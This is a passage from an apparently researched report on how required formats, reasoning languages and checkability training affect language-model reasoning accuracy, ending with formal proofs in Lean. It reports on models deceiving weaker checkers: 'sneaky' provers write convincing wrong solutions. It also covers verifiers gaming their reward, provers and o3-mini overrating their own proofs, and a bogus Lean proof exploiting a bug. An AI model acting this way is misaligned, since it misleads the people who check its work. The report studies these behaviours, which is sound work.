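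The final R1 led R1-Zero by 1.9 points on AIME, or just over half a problem out of 30, but trailed it by 9.3 points on CNMO and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond. Shaping looked better for mathematics in the original version of the research, from January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that in that version R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME and R1 scored 79.8%, as it did in the later version, for a lead of 8.8 points. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the early version also gave better performance than R1-Zero as a reason for using readable demonstrations. The figures in *Nature* support that claim for programming and following instructions, but not for CNMO or GPQA Diamond.

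### Too many differences for a clean comparison

None of these gaps shows how much readability alone hurt performance. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was trained with demonstrations, a language reward, hundreds of thousands of further examples and judges of helpfulness. Some of these additions had little to do with how R1 wrote its reasoning. The examples of ordinary tasks, for instance, could explain the gain in following instructions.

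The two models also differed in their amount of training and their length limits. R1-Zero used about 101,000 hours of processor time. R1 used about 41,000, plus 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data, but it also benefited from some of R1-Zero's training because it learned from solutions that R1-Zero had worked out. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens per attempt, and the model's accuracy jumped. R1 was limited to 32,768 tokens in its first round of reinforcement learning.

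Guo and colleagues don't report how readable the reasoning was after each stage. Their tests of user preference don't measure this, because the judging model saw only the final write-up. R1's reasoning was probably easier to read, since DeepSeek had removed mixed languages and long paragraphs from its examples. But Guo and colleagues didn't ask people to find mistakes in both models' reasoning, so we don't know whether readers could check R1's more reliably.

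*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* raises the alternative of letting the model think in any language and translating the result for the user. DeepSeek did something similar when it prepared the demonstrations. Translation would serve users without harming the reasoning, but a translator that tidied up a gap in the argument could hide the mistake readers needed to see.

### Making models reason in the user's language

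Changing only the language of the reasoning measures the cost more directly. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with six reasoning models and questions in 11 languages. In one condition, the researchers simply instructed the model to think in a particular language. In the other, they also started its reasoning with a sentence in that language saying that it would think in that language, and the model usually continued in it. These are the results on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025.

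| Model (parameters) | Reasoned in the requested language | Accuracy | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (1.5 billion) | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 44% |
| R1-Distill (7 billion) | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 52% |
| R1-Distill (14 billion) | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 47% |
| R1-Distill (32 billion) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 33% |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 45% |
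| Skywork-OR1 (32 billion) | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 34% |

Every model lost at least a third of its accuracy. The two largest models lost the smallest share, the opposite of what expertise reversal would predict. In percentage points, however, the larger Skywork model lost slightly more than the smaller one (15.2 versus 14.0).

The loss also depended on how hard the problems were. On translated school arithmetic, the largest R1-Distill model rose from 70.2% to 71.7%, while on hard science questions it fell from 40.3% to 33.4%. This resembles Fan's finding that JSON hurt most on problems that were hard for the model.

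Qi and colleagues' comparison has no baseline in which the models were free to choose their language, because even the ordinary prompt specified one. The models often ignored that instruction. When asked to think in French, the largest R1-Distill model almost always thought in English, and the researchers saw the same problem in the full R1. Thinking in English consistently gave higher accuracy, even when the question was in another language. Requiring another language therefore moved the models from a method they had practised to one they had practised less. The same kind of conflict may explain some of the harm that guidance does to skilled students.

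If lack of practice is the cause, requiring a common language should lower accuracy less than requiring a rare one. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found this in models trained to reason in English. Requiring them to reason in the language of the question typically changed scores by only 1 or 2 points when that language had plenty of training text. But the method with nearly perfect compliance also had the worst accuracy. In Telugu and Swahili, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 4 to 5 points higher with a lighter method, based on translating the word "wait", than with stronger ones.

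Training can make a model reason in the requested language more often, without a prompt that starts the reasoning for it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 100 or 250 solved problems in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made it keep to the language more often, but its accuracy still fell. Such small sets may teach a model which language to use without giving it enough practice reasoning in that language to do it well.

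*R3S* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for multilingual reasoning, used demonstrations only for the model that most needed them. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was much worse at writing in the target languages than two small Qwen3 models, so the researchers fine-tuned it on correct solutions in those languages before reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models skipped this step. The researchers didn't test the effect of this choice, so the study doesn't show how much the demonstrations helped.

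### Strict formats and weaker base models

A model may lack the skill to use a required language or layout. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, by R1-Zero's general method. Their main runs gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format reward. They also tried a strict rule that gave −1 to any response in the wrong format, such as one that didn't put its answer in a box.

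The strict rule did the most harm to models that followed instructions poorly, and training collapsed for some of them. It also hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which already followed instructions well, but only later in training. Zeng and colleagues argue that the rule penalises exploration, because the model learns to avoid attempts that break the format even if the reasoning is promising.

Suppose a weak model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are right but unboxed, one is wrong but boxed, and five are wrong and unboxed. Under the strict rule, the boxed wrong answer gets 0 and the rest get −1, so the average is −0.875. The update makes the boxed wrong answer more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and both right answers slightly less likely. If the reward depended only on correctness, the update would favour the two right answers. A model that nearly always boxes its answers would rarely have this problem.

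These results don't fit a simple pattern where required formats help weak models and harm strong ones. Putting the answer in a box is extra work, like adding JSON brackets, and the weaker models hadn't mastered it. R1-Zero also had a format reward and still improved greatly, but it started from a much stronger base model.

Demonstrations had a different effect from format rewards. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on conventional step-by-step solutions before reinforcement learning, it improved quickly at first but ended up performing worse than it did without the fine-tuning. This supports DeepSeek's hypothesis that imitation can limit exploration. But the experiment didn't use long solutions with the checks and corrections that R1-Zero had developed.

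Training on solutions of that longer kind helped smaller models much more than free exploration did. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 updates, and fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and 40.2%. In earlier trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone had not meaningfully improved AIME scores, and the models repeated themselves as their responses grew longer.

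Zeng and colleagues had more success with small models, perhaps because they matched the difficulty of the problems to each model. All ten models improved. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses that checked or reconsidered earlier work rose from almost zero to about half, without any demonstrations. The oldest model, Mistral-7B, also became more accurate, but some of its long responses were incoherent text in several languages. R1-Zero also mixed languages but reasoned well, so we can't tell from mixed languages alone whether a model's reasoning has broken down or is only hard to read.

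## Solutions written for a weaker checker

DeepSeek gave R1 readable examples to learn from but didn't test whether readers could catch its mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had already built a test of that kind into training in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They rewarded a large model for solutions that a much smaller model could judge, without enforcing any particular structure. People then found the solutions easier to judge too. But the model solved fewer problems than a copy rewarded only for right answers, a loss known as the legibility tax.

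### A helpful writer and a sneaky one

The large model, the prover, writes solutions to school word problems. The small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write convincing but wrong solutions, which give the verifier mistakes to practise on.

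Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from right and wrong solutions to the same problem to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, playing each role half of the time.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training set for the next round.

Both models restart from their original versions each round, so the verifier gets harder to fool only because its training set contains better deceptions. Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and an enlarged set of GSM8K problems. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute. A program compared final answers with the known ones, so nobody had to grade individual steps.

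The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one, for a problem about a lemonade stall, rambles about the seller's relatives. A later one is for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. They need 3 gallons, so each should pay $75. The sneaky solution is tidy and sensible except that it gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to 4 gallons and ends with $100 each.

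### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability with two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x has the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). For a prover π:

- Completeness means that the prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution: c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for all x.
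- Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted: for every such prover π′ and all x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The two conditions rule out a verifier that accepts everything, which would be unsound, and one that rejects everything, which would be sound but useless. Real networks meet neither condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a verifier that accepts most right solutions and resists a limited set of attacks. "Right" refers only to the final answer, so solution B to the baker's problem would count as right.

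### What the prover's reward puts first

Let q be 1 if a solution does what the prover's role asks and 0 if it doesn't. The theoretical reward r(v, q) ranks solutions by two rules:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A helpful prover should therefore prefer any correct solution to any incorrect one, and the more convincing of two correct ones. The verifier chooses its strategy first in this game. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover could be any function, the game's equilibria would be exactly the cases that satisfy completeness and soundness.

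The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first rule. It subtracts the group's average verifier score from each solution's score. Every solution at or below the average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution above the average gets the difference as a positive reward if it fits the role and as a negative one if it doesn't. These are invented scores for a prover in the helpful role.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward |
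|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 |

The unconvincing right solution earns less than the convincing wrong one. Some of the later loss in accuracy may come from this choice.

Training worked less well with a reward that kept the theoretical order. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without checking the mathematics. A tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout that training. With the better reward, it could do so in early rounds, but by the last round its accuracy was close to chance.

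### Forty-five seconds per solution

To find out whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors judged the solutions more slowly and less accurately. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

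Over the rounds of checkability training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover also solved substantially more problems than the starting model.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to check is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 contractors worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The pilot also tested quick checking, since contractors had a 45-second limit. A reader with half an hour might be able to check a long solution that solves the problem three ways.

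How well the method works depends on how much less compute the verifier has than the prover. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced degenerate solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The researchers suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also explain these failures.

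### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that accuracy in the OpenAI experiment was about 60% after checkability training and 80% after training for correctness alone, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic. Their prover had to work out the answer and present it to the verifier in the same text, so any pressure to write clearly also affected its reasoning. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. They suggest training one model to solve problems freely and another to turn its reasoning into a proof for the reader. This would also avoid direct pressure on the chain of thought, because they fear such pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

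### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. A sneaky translator, given the right answer so that it could avoid it, wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers.

They also redefined completeness to require the verifier to accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct: if c(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1. A prover that fails on hard problems can still meet this requirement, so checkability is separate from ability. The translator must be faithful, which here means only that its final answer matches the solver's.

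The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives results on 1,024 school word problems.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained to be both right and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator lowered the system's accuracy by about one problem in 1,024. But its prompt contained the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so almost any translator that followed instructions would have preserved accuracy. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found its solutions easier to check. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

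One of their samples shows how a shorter solution can be worse. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver writes that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the translator included both calculations. After eight rounds, it included only the first and then gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator showed the same working but gave the answer as 126. Because 126 matches the last calculation shown and 168 doesn't, a reader checking only for consistency would choose the wrong solution.

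The translator also has to produce convincing versions of the solver's wrong answers, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has the same task as the sneaky one. The reward they use in practice penalises convincing versions of wrong answers, but it penalises unconvincing versions more. A version that scores below its group's average gets −2, while one that scores above it loses the number of standard deviations between its score and the average, which is at most about 1.7 in a group of four. Training can therefore make wrong answers more persuasive, and users depend on the verifier to reject them.

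The single prover's 22.3% probably overstates the accuracy lost by writing for a weaker checker. It lost about 60% of the solver's accuracy, whereas the OpenAI prover lost about a quarter. Kim and Lee point out that the single prover couldn't reason before writing for the verifier, while the solver could write up to 2,048 tokens before the translator began. They also used a different training algorithm, verifier loss and prompts from OpenAI's, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover was no longer catching up. Letting the single prover reason privately first would make the comparison fairer and might recover much of the accuracy without a second model, just as reasoning before formatting reduced the losses from JSON.

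### Tests on newer models

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, measured the trade-off on two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models. They cut off a model's reasoning a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and had three "listener" models finish it. The model that wrote the reasoning earned more reward the more often the listeners reached its answer, whether or not that answer was right.

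They compared this with rewarding right answers, with adding the two rewards together, and with keeping them apart. In the last version, they first trained the model on the listeners' agreement, then fine-tuned it on right answers but not on the text of the reasoning. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. The averages cover four tests, of which ZebraLogicBench, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, is by far the largest.

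| Training | Average accuracy | ZebraLogicBench | Average legibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 32.6% | 93.2 |
| Listeners' agreement only | 48.1% | 28.9% | 94.7 |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 38.3% | 91.1 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 33.5% | 93.2 |
| Agreement first, answers separately | 53.0% | 35.7% | 94.1 |

Compared with the model trained for right answers, average accuracy was 5.9 points lower with training for agreement alone and 1 point lower when the two goals were kept separate. On ZebraLogicBench, the separate version still trailed by 2.6 points. The other three tests have at most 250 questions each, so a 1-point difference in the average could easily be chance. Combining the rewards worked badly because the reward for right answers stopped improving. The second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, showed much the same pattern in accuracy. The ratings came from another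 language model and differ by less than 4 points, so they don't show how much a human reader would gain.

Models not trained for legibility also differ widely in how easy their reasoning is to follow. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether weaker models could finish partial solutions taken from 84,396 chains of thought by 12 open models. More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to the weaker ones (a rank correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most helpful and ranked at least joint third for accuracy, at 70%, so good reasoning can also be easy to follow.

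On mathematics, weak models were also better at judging the more helpful reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the checkers didn't know the relevant facts. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar limit when one model questions another about its answer. The verdicts separated reliable from unreliable answers on graduate-level science, but were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, where the checker lacked knowledge that clear writing can't supply.

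A weaker checker is useful only if checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives evidence that it is for open-ended frontier mathematics, where models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. But each model checked its own solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much weaker than the solver a useful checker can be.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models' correct solutions to 382 competition problems on qualities such as conciseness and simplicity. These qualities were mostly only weakly related to accuracy, and the most accurate models led on four of the five measures. Prompts could make solutions more concise or simpler, but often reduced correctness moderately. A smaller version of the tax may therefore persist in much stronger models, at least when a prompt imposes the style. Like the other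 2026 studies here, the study used models rather than people as readers.

### Whether some loss is unavoidable

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that reinforcement learning on final answers has a built-in tradeoff between earning reward and keeping the chain of thought close to human language. They prove that the wording can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the wording. Supervised fine-tuning limits the drift, because the model has to match fixed examples. They also prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward.

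The second result is weaker than it sounds. It measures drift over the reasoning and the answer together, as the average over problems x of

KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, π is the model's, and KL is a standard measure of how poorly π predicts what P produces. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and the model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. The measure rises by about 0.45 even if the chain of thought stays exactly the same, because the model has become worse at predicting human mistakes.

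Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model reached right answers after reasoning that pointed to wrong ones, its words would have changed meaning. They also say they haven't established how much drift practical training requires, so their theorem is compatible with either a tax of 20 points or one too small to notice.

### Checking an answer and understanding how the model found it

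A person can check some claims without knowing how they were produced. Suppose a model says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. In Freivalds' check, the person picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the check misses the error at most half the time, so five checks, each with a new random list, all miss it at most 1 time in 32. Passing all five is strong evidence that C is right, but it doesn't show how the model got C.

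Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use this example in a theory of checkers who make mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all five checks about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim more chances to fail. They prove that, under some conditions, several small checks can meet the targets for both accepting true claims and rejecting false ones when one reading of the whole argument, with the same total effort, can't. They tested related procedures only in simulations between language models.

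A translated solution serves the same purpose. Suppose the solver guesses that the baker has 8 rolls left and confirms it by working backwards, and the translator then writes out solution A. The solution is valid and anyone can check it, but it doesn't reveal the guess. That wouldn't matter to the baker, but it would to a developer who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem, or whether it used a hint it shouldn't have had. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which requires an account of the model's own reasoning, and note that a solution can have either without the other.

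Separating solving from translating keeps the solver's text available to anyone studying the model, without pressure to make it look convincing. The translator can also write for different audiences. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may want a compressed argument while a novice needs the missing steps, and a developer could produce both from one solution without retraining the solver.

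Even the solver's original text is an imperfect guide to how it reached the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning to measure how much each step changed the probability of its eventual answer. In one geometry solution, two steps began with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested looking for an error. One left the probability unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

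They then trained models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. These models scored about half of the maximum that the noisy measurements allowed on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on solutions with right answers. The results, which come mostly from small models with thinking switched off, suggest that a reader can follow every line of a correct solution and still not know which lines were influential.

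A translator has to follow the solver's reasoning to rewrite it, and that may get harder as solvers improve. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs developed different language even with the same starting model and problems, so a model that can follow one solver's reasoning may have trouble with another's. A translator that can't follow the reasoning still has the answer, and Kim and Lee's method would give a convincing invented derivation the same reward as a faithful translation.

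## Proofs, where the required form is part of the task

The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author found it, and someone who asks for a proof won't accept an answer alone. Proofs are therefore the strongest case for requiring capable models to follow a strict form.

### Right answers, invalid proofs

In early 2025, reasoning models did well in competitions that mark only the final numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each worth 7 points. Eleven models each tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each proof.

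DeepSeek's original R1, which had solved about 80% of the AIME 2024 problems, averaged 2.0 points out of 42. A later version of R1 had the best average, 12.6. Only one of the 168 attempts by the seven weakest models earned full marks.

One problem asks which positive whole numbers k make

[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is every even k. Odd values are easy to rule out, because n = 2 gives (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. A model could guess the answer from a few small cases, and an answer checker would pass it. The best average score on this problem was 0.3 out of 7.

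QwQ, an open reasoning model, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for putting one answer in a box, a form that suits numerical problems but not this kind.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and other models couldn't reliably correct them. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution and had them grade the attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own attempts 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9.

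Models have improved a lot since then. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and Scientific American reported the same score for an experimental OpenAI system. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 completed all six IMO 2026 problems in tests for the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). But *Beyond Benchmarks* found that models often write supposed proofs of false statements, so even a strong model's proofs need checking.

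### Training a grader to judge rigour

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek trained a model to write rigorous proofs in ordinary language. They started with a verifier that reads a finished proof, lists any faults and gives a score:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified.
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or omitted details.
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

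Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on this scale. Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was the verifier's score and s was the mathematician's. The reward was zero if the verifier's report didn't follow the required layout.

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the faults it reported did not exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports and trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its proof scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so part of it could come from the verifier learning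 to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a prover. Early provers tended to declare their own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore required an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the assessed score) × (quality of the assessment).

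The next table applies the formula to five cases, assuming the right layout and full marks for the quality of the assessment.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gains something by admitting that a proof fails, but much more by fixing it. But even if a proof has only a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, the prover maximises this part of its reward by claiming a 1.

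As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults the verifier reported. The results became training labels for the next verifier, and in the last two rounds they replaced human labels entirely.

For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

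These scores show that a model can learn to write rigorous proofs under a learned grader. They don't show how much each part of the reward contributed, because DeepSeek didn't report results for a model trained without the self-assessment reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but dropped that reward. The resulting system, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Good results therefore don't require the self-assessment reward, although this system also used separate verification and a great deal of computation.

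### Whole proofs and isolated steps

DeepSeek had given up on step graders while developing R1, partly because models learn to exploit them. The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 is also a learned grader, but it judges the whole proof, so it can catch omissions. For example, a solution to the problem about k could prove that every even number works and never mention odd numbers. A grader that checks one line at a time might find no false line, but a whole-proof grader can deduct marks for the missing case. It can also give zero to the empty sentence that earned full marks from the Qwen step grader, because that sentence doesn't address the problem.

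Judging the finished proof also leaves the model free to make false starts. DeepSeek prompts the prover to look for and fix faults before giving its final response, and the layout rules cover only that response. The grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) go further and allow full marks for a submission that includes failed attempts, as long as it ends with a complete proof.

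The price is less detailed feedback, because the prover gets one score for the whole proof, much as in outcome supervision.

Model graders can still share mistakes. At IMO 2026, two separate sets of model graders gave the submissions by Moshkov and colleagues about 32 points, 2 more than the official graders did. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave 1 point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect a blind spot common to model-based verification. If they are right, adding more model graders wouldn't fix it.

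### A program that checks every inference

Lean avoids that problem by not using a language model to check the proof. It is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every inference. Here is a theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_sum (a b : ℕ) : Even (2 * a + 2 * b) :=
  ⟨a + b, by ring⟩
```

The first line is the claim that 2a + 2b is even for all natural numbers a and b. In Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The second line uses a + b as r and has Lean check by algebra that 2a + 2b = (a + b) + (a + b).

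If a model offered `a` instead of `a + b`, Lean would reject the proof, because `2a + 2b` doesn't generally equal `a + a`. Lean ignores comments, so a confident explanation there would make no difference. Phrases such as "clearly" or "it is easy to see" can persuade a human or a model grader, but the kernel accepts no equivalent as a step.

But acceptance guarantees only the theorem as written. Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and accidentally requires an exponent that is both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement is vacuously true and has a very short proof. People still have to check that a formal statement means what they intended. One formalisation team said on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, that it had checked its critical statements by hand.

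They also need to check the axioms, the statements a proof assumes without proving them. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) openly used an axiom that makes every statement true, so that mathematicians could state theorems in Lean without proving them. Anyone who overlooked such an axiom could mistake an assumption for a proof.

Software bugs are a further risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short, bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a disagreement between two ways of evaluating a piece of text, one of which relied on compiled code outside the kernel. Lean's command for listing axioms showed that the proof relied on an extra assumption, and Lean's developers fixed the bug.

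### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in an earlier version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in August 2026. It took them 11 days. The proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, while Wiles's is 129 pages. Much of the extra length comes from steps that human readers can fill in and from published results that nobody had yet formalised.

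Some imposed structure helped the agents. In earlier attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could prove one theorem while assuming the statements it depended on, which other agents proved. The platform organised the work without dictating how to prove each theorem. Anthropic didn't run a controlled comparison.

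The reasoning behind the proof was far less orderly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes passages in which Claude misremembers facts, drops ideas and corrects itself. In one, it recalled a class number (a count used in algebra) as 1, found that this didn't fit a standard formula, and eventually concluded that it was 2. A style rule against second thoughts would have penalised this passage.

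Agents also reviewed one another's theorem statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. Another agent objected, and the first found its mistake. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but the review could save the agents from wasting time looking for one.

Anthropic then recompiled all 29,511 theorems as a single project. The final theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that it matched a reference statement, which people could check easily because it involves only elementary arithmetic. An independently written version of the kernel accepted the whole proof.

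A theorem about more advanced objects is harder to check in this way, because its meaning depends on many definitions. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of agents that formalised the classification in 24 days, using 43.1 million lines of Lean. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills about 15,000 pages.

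In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and they used an alternative route for that part. The strict form revealed problems that expert readers had missed or left uncorrected, and a new argument could satisfy it as readily as an old one.

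### Why strictness costs less here

The rules that lowered accuracy in earlier cases, such as those requiring JSON or a particular language, often had little to do with whether the reasoning was right. Lean's syntax is also demanding, but it lets a program check each inference, and any valid method can pass. Lean's rules apply only to what the model submits, so Claude could explore using any mix of notation and half-finished thoughts it found useful.

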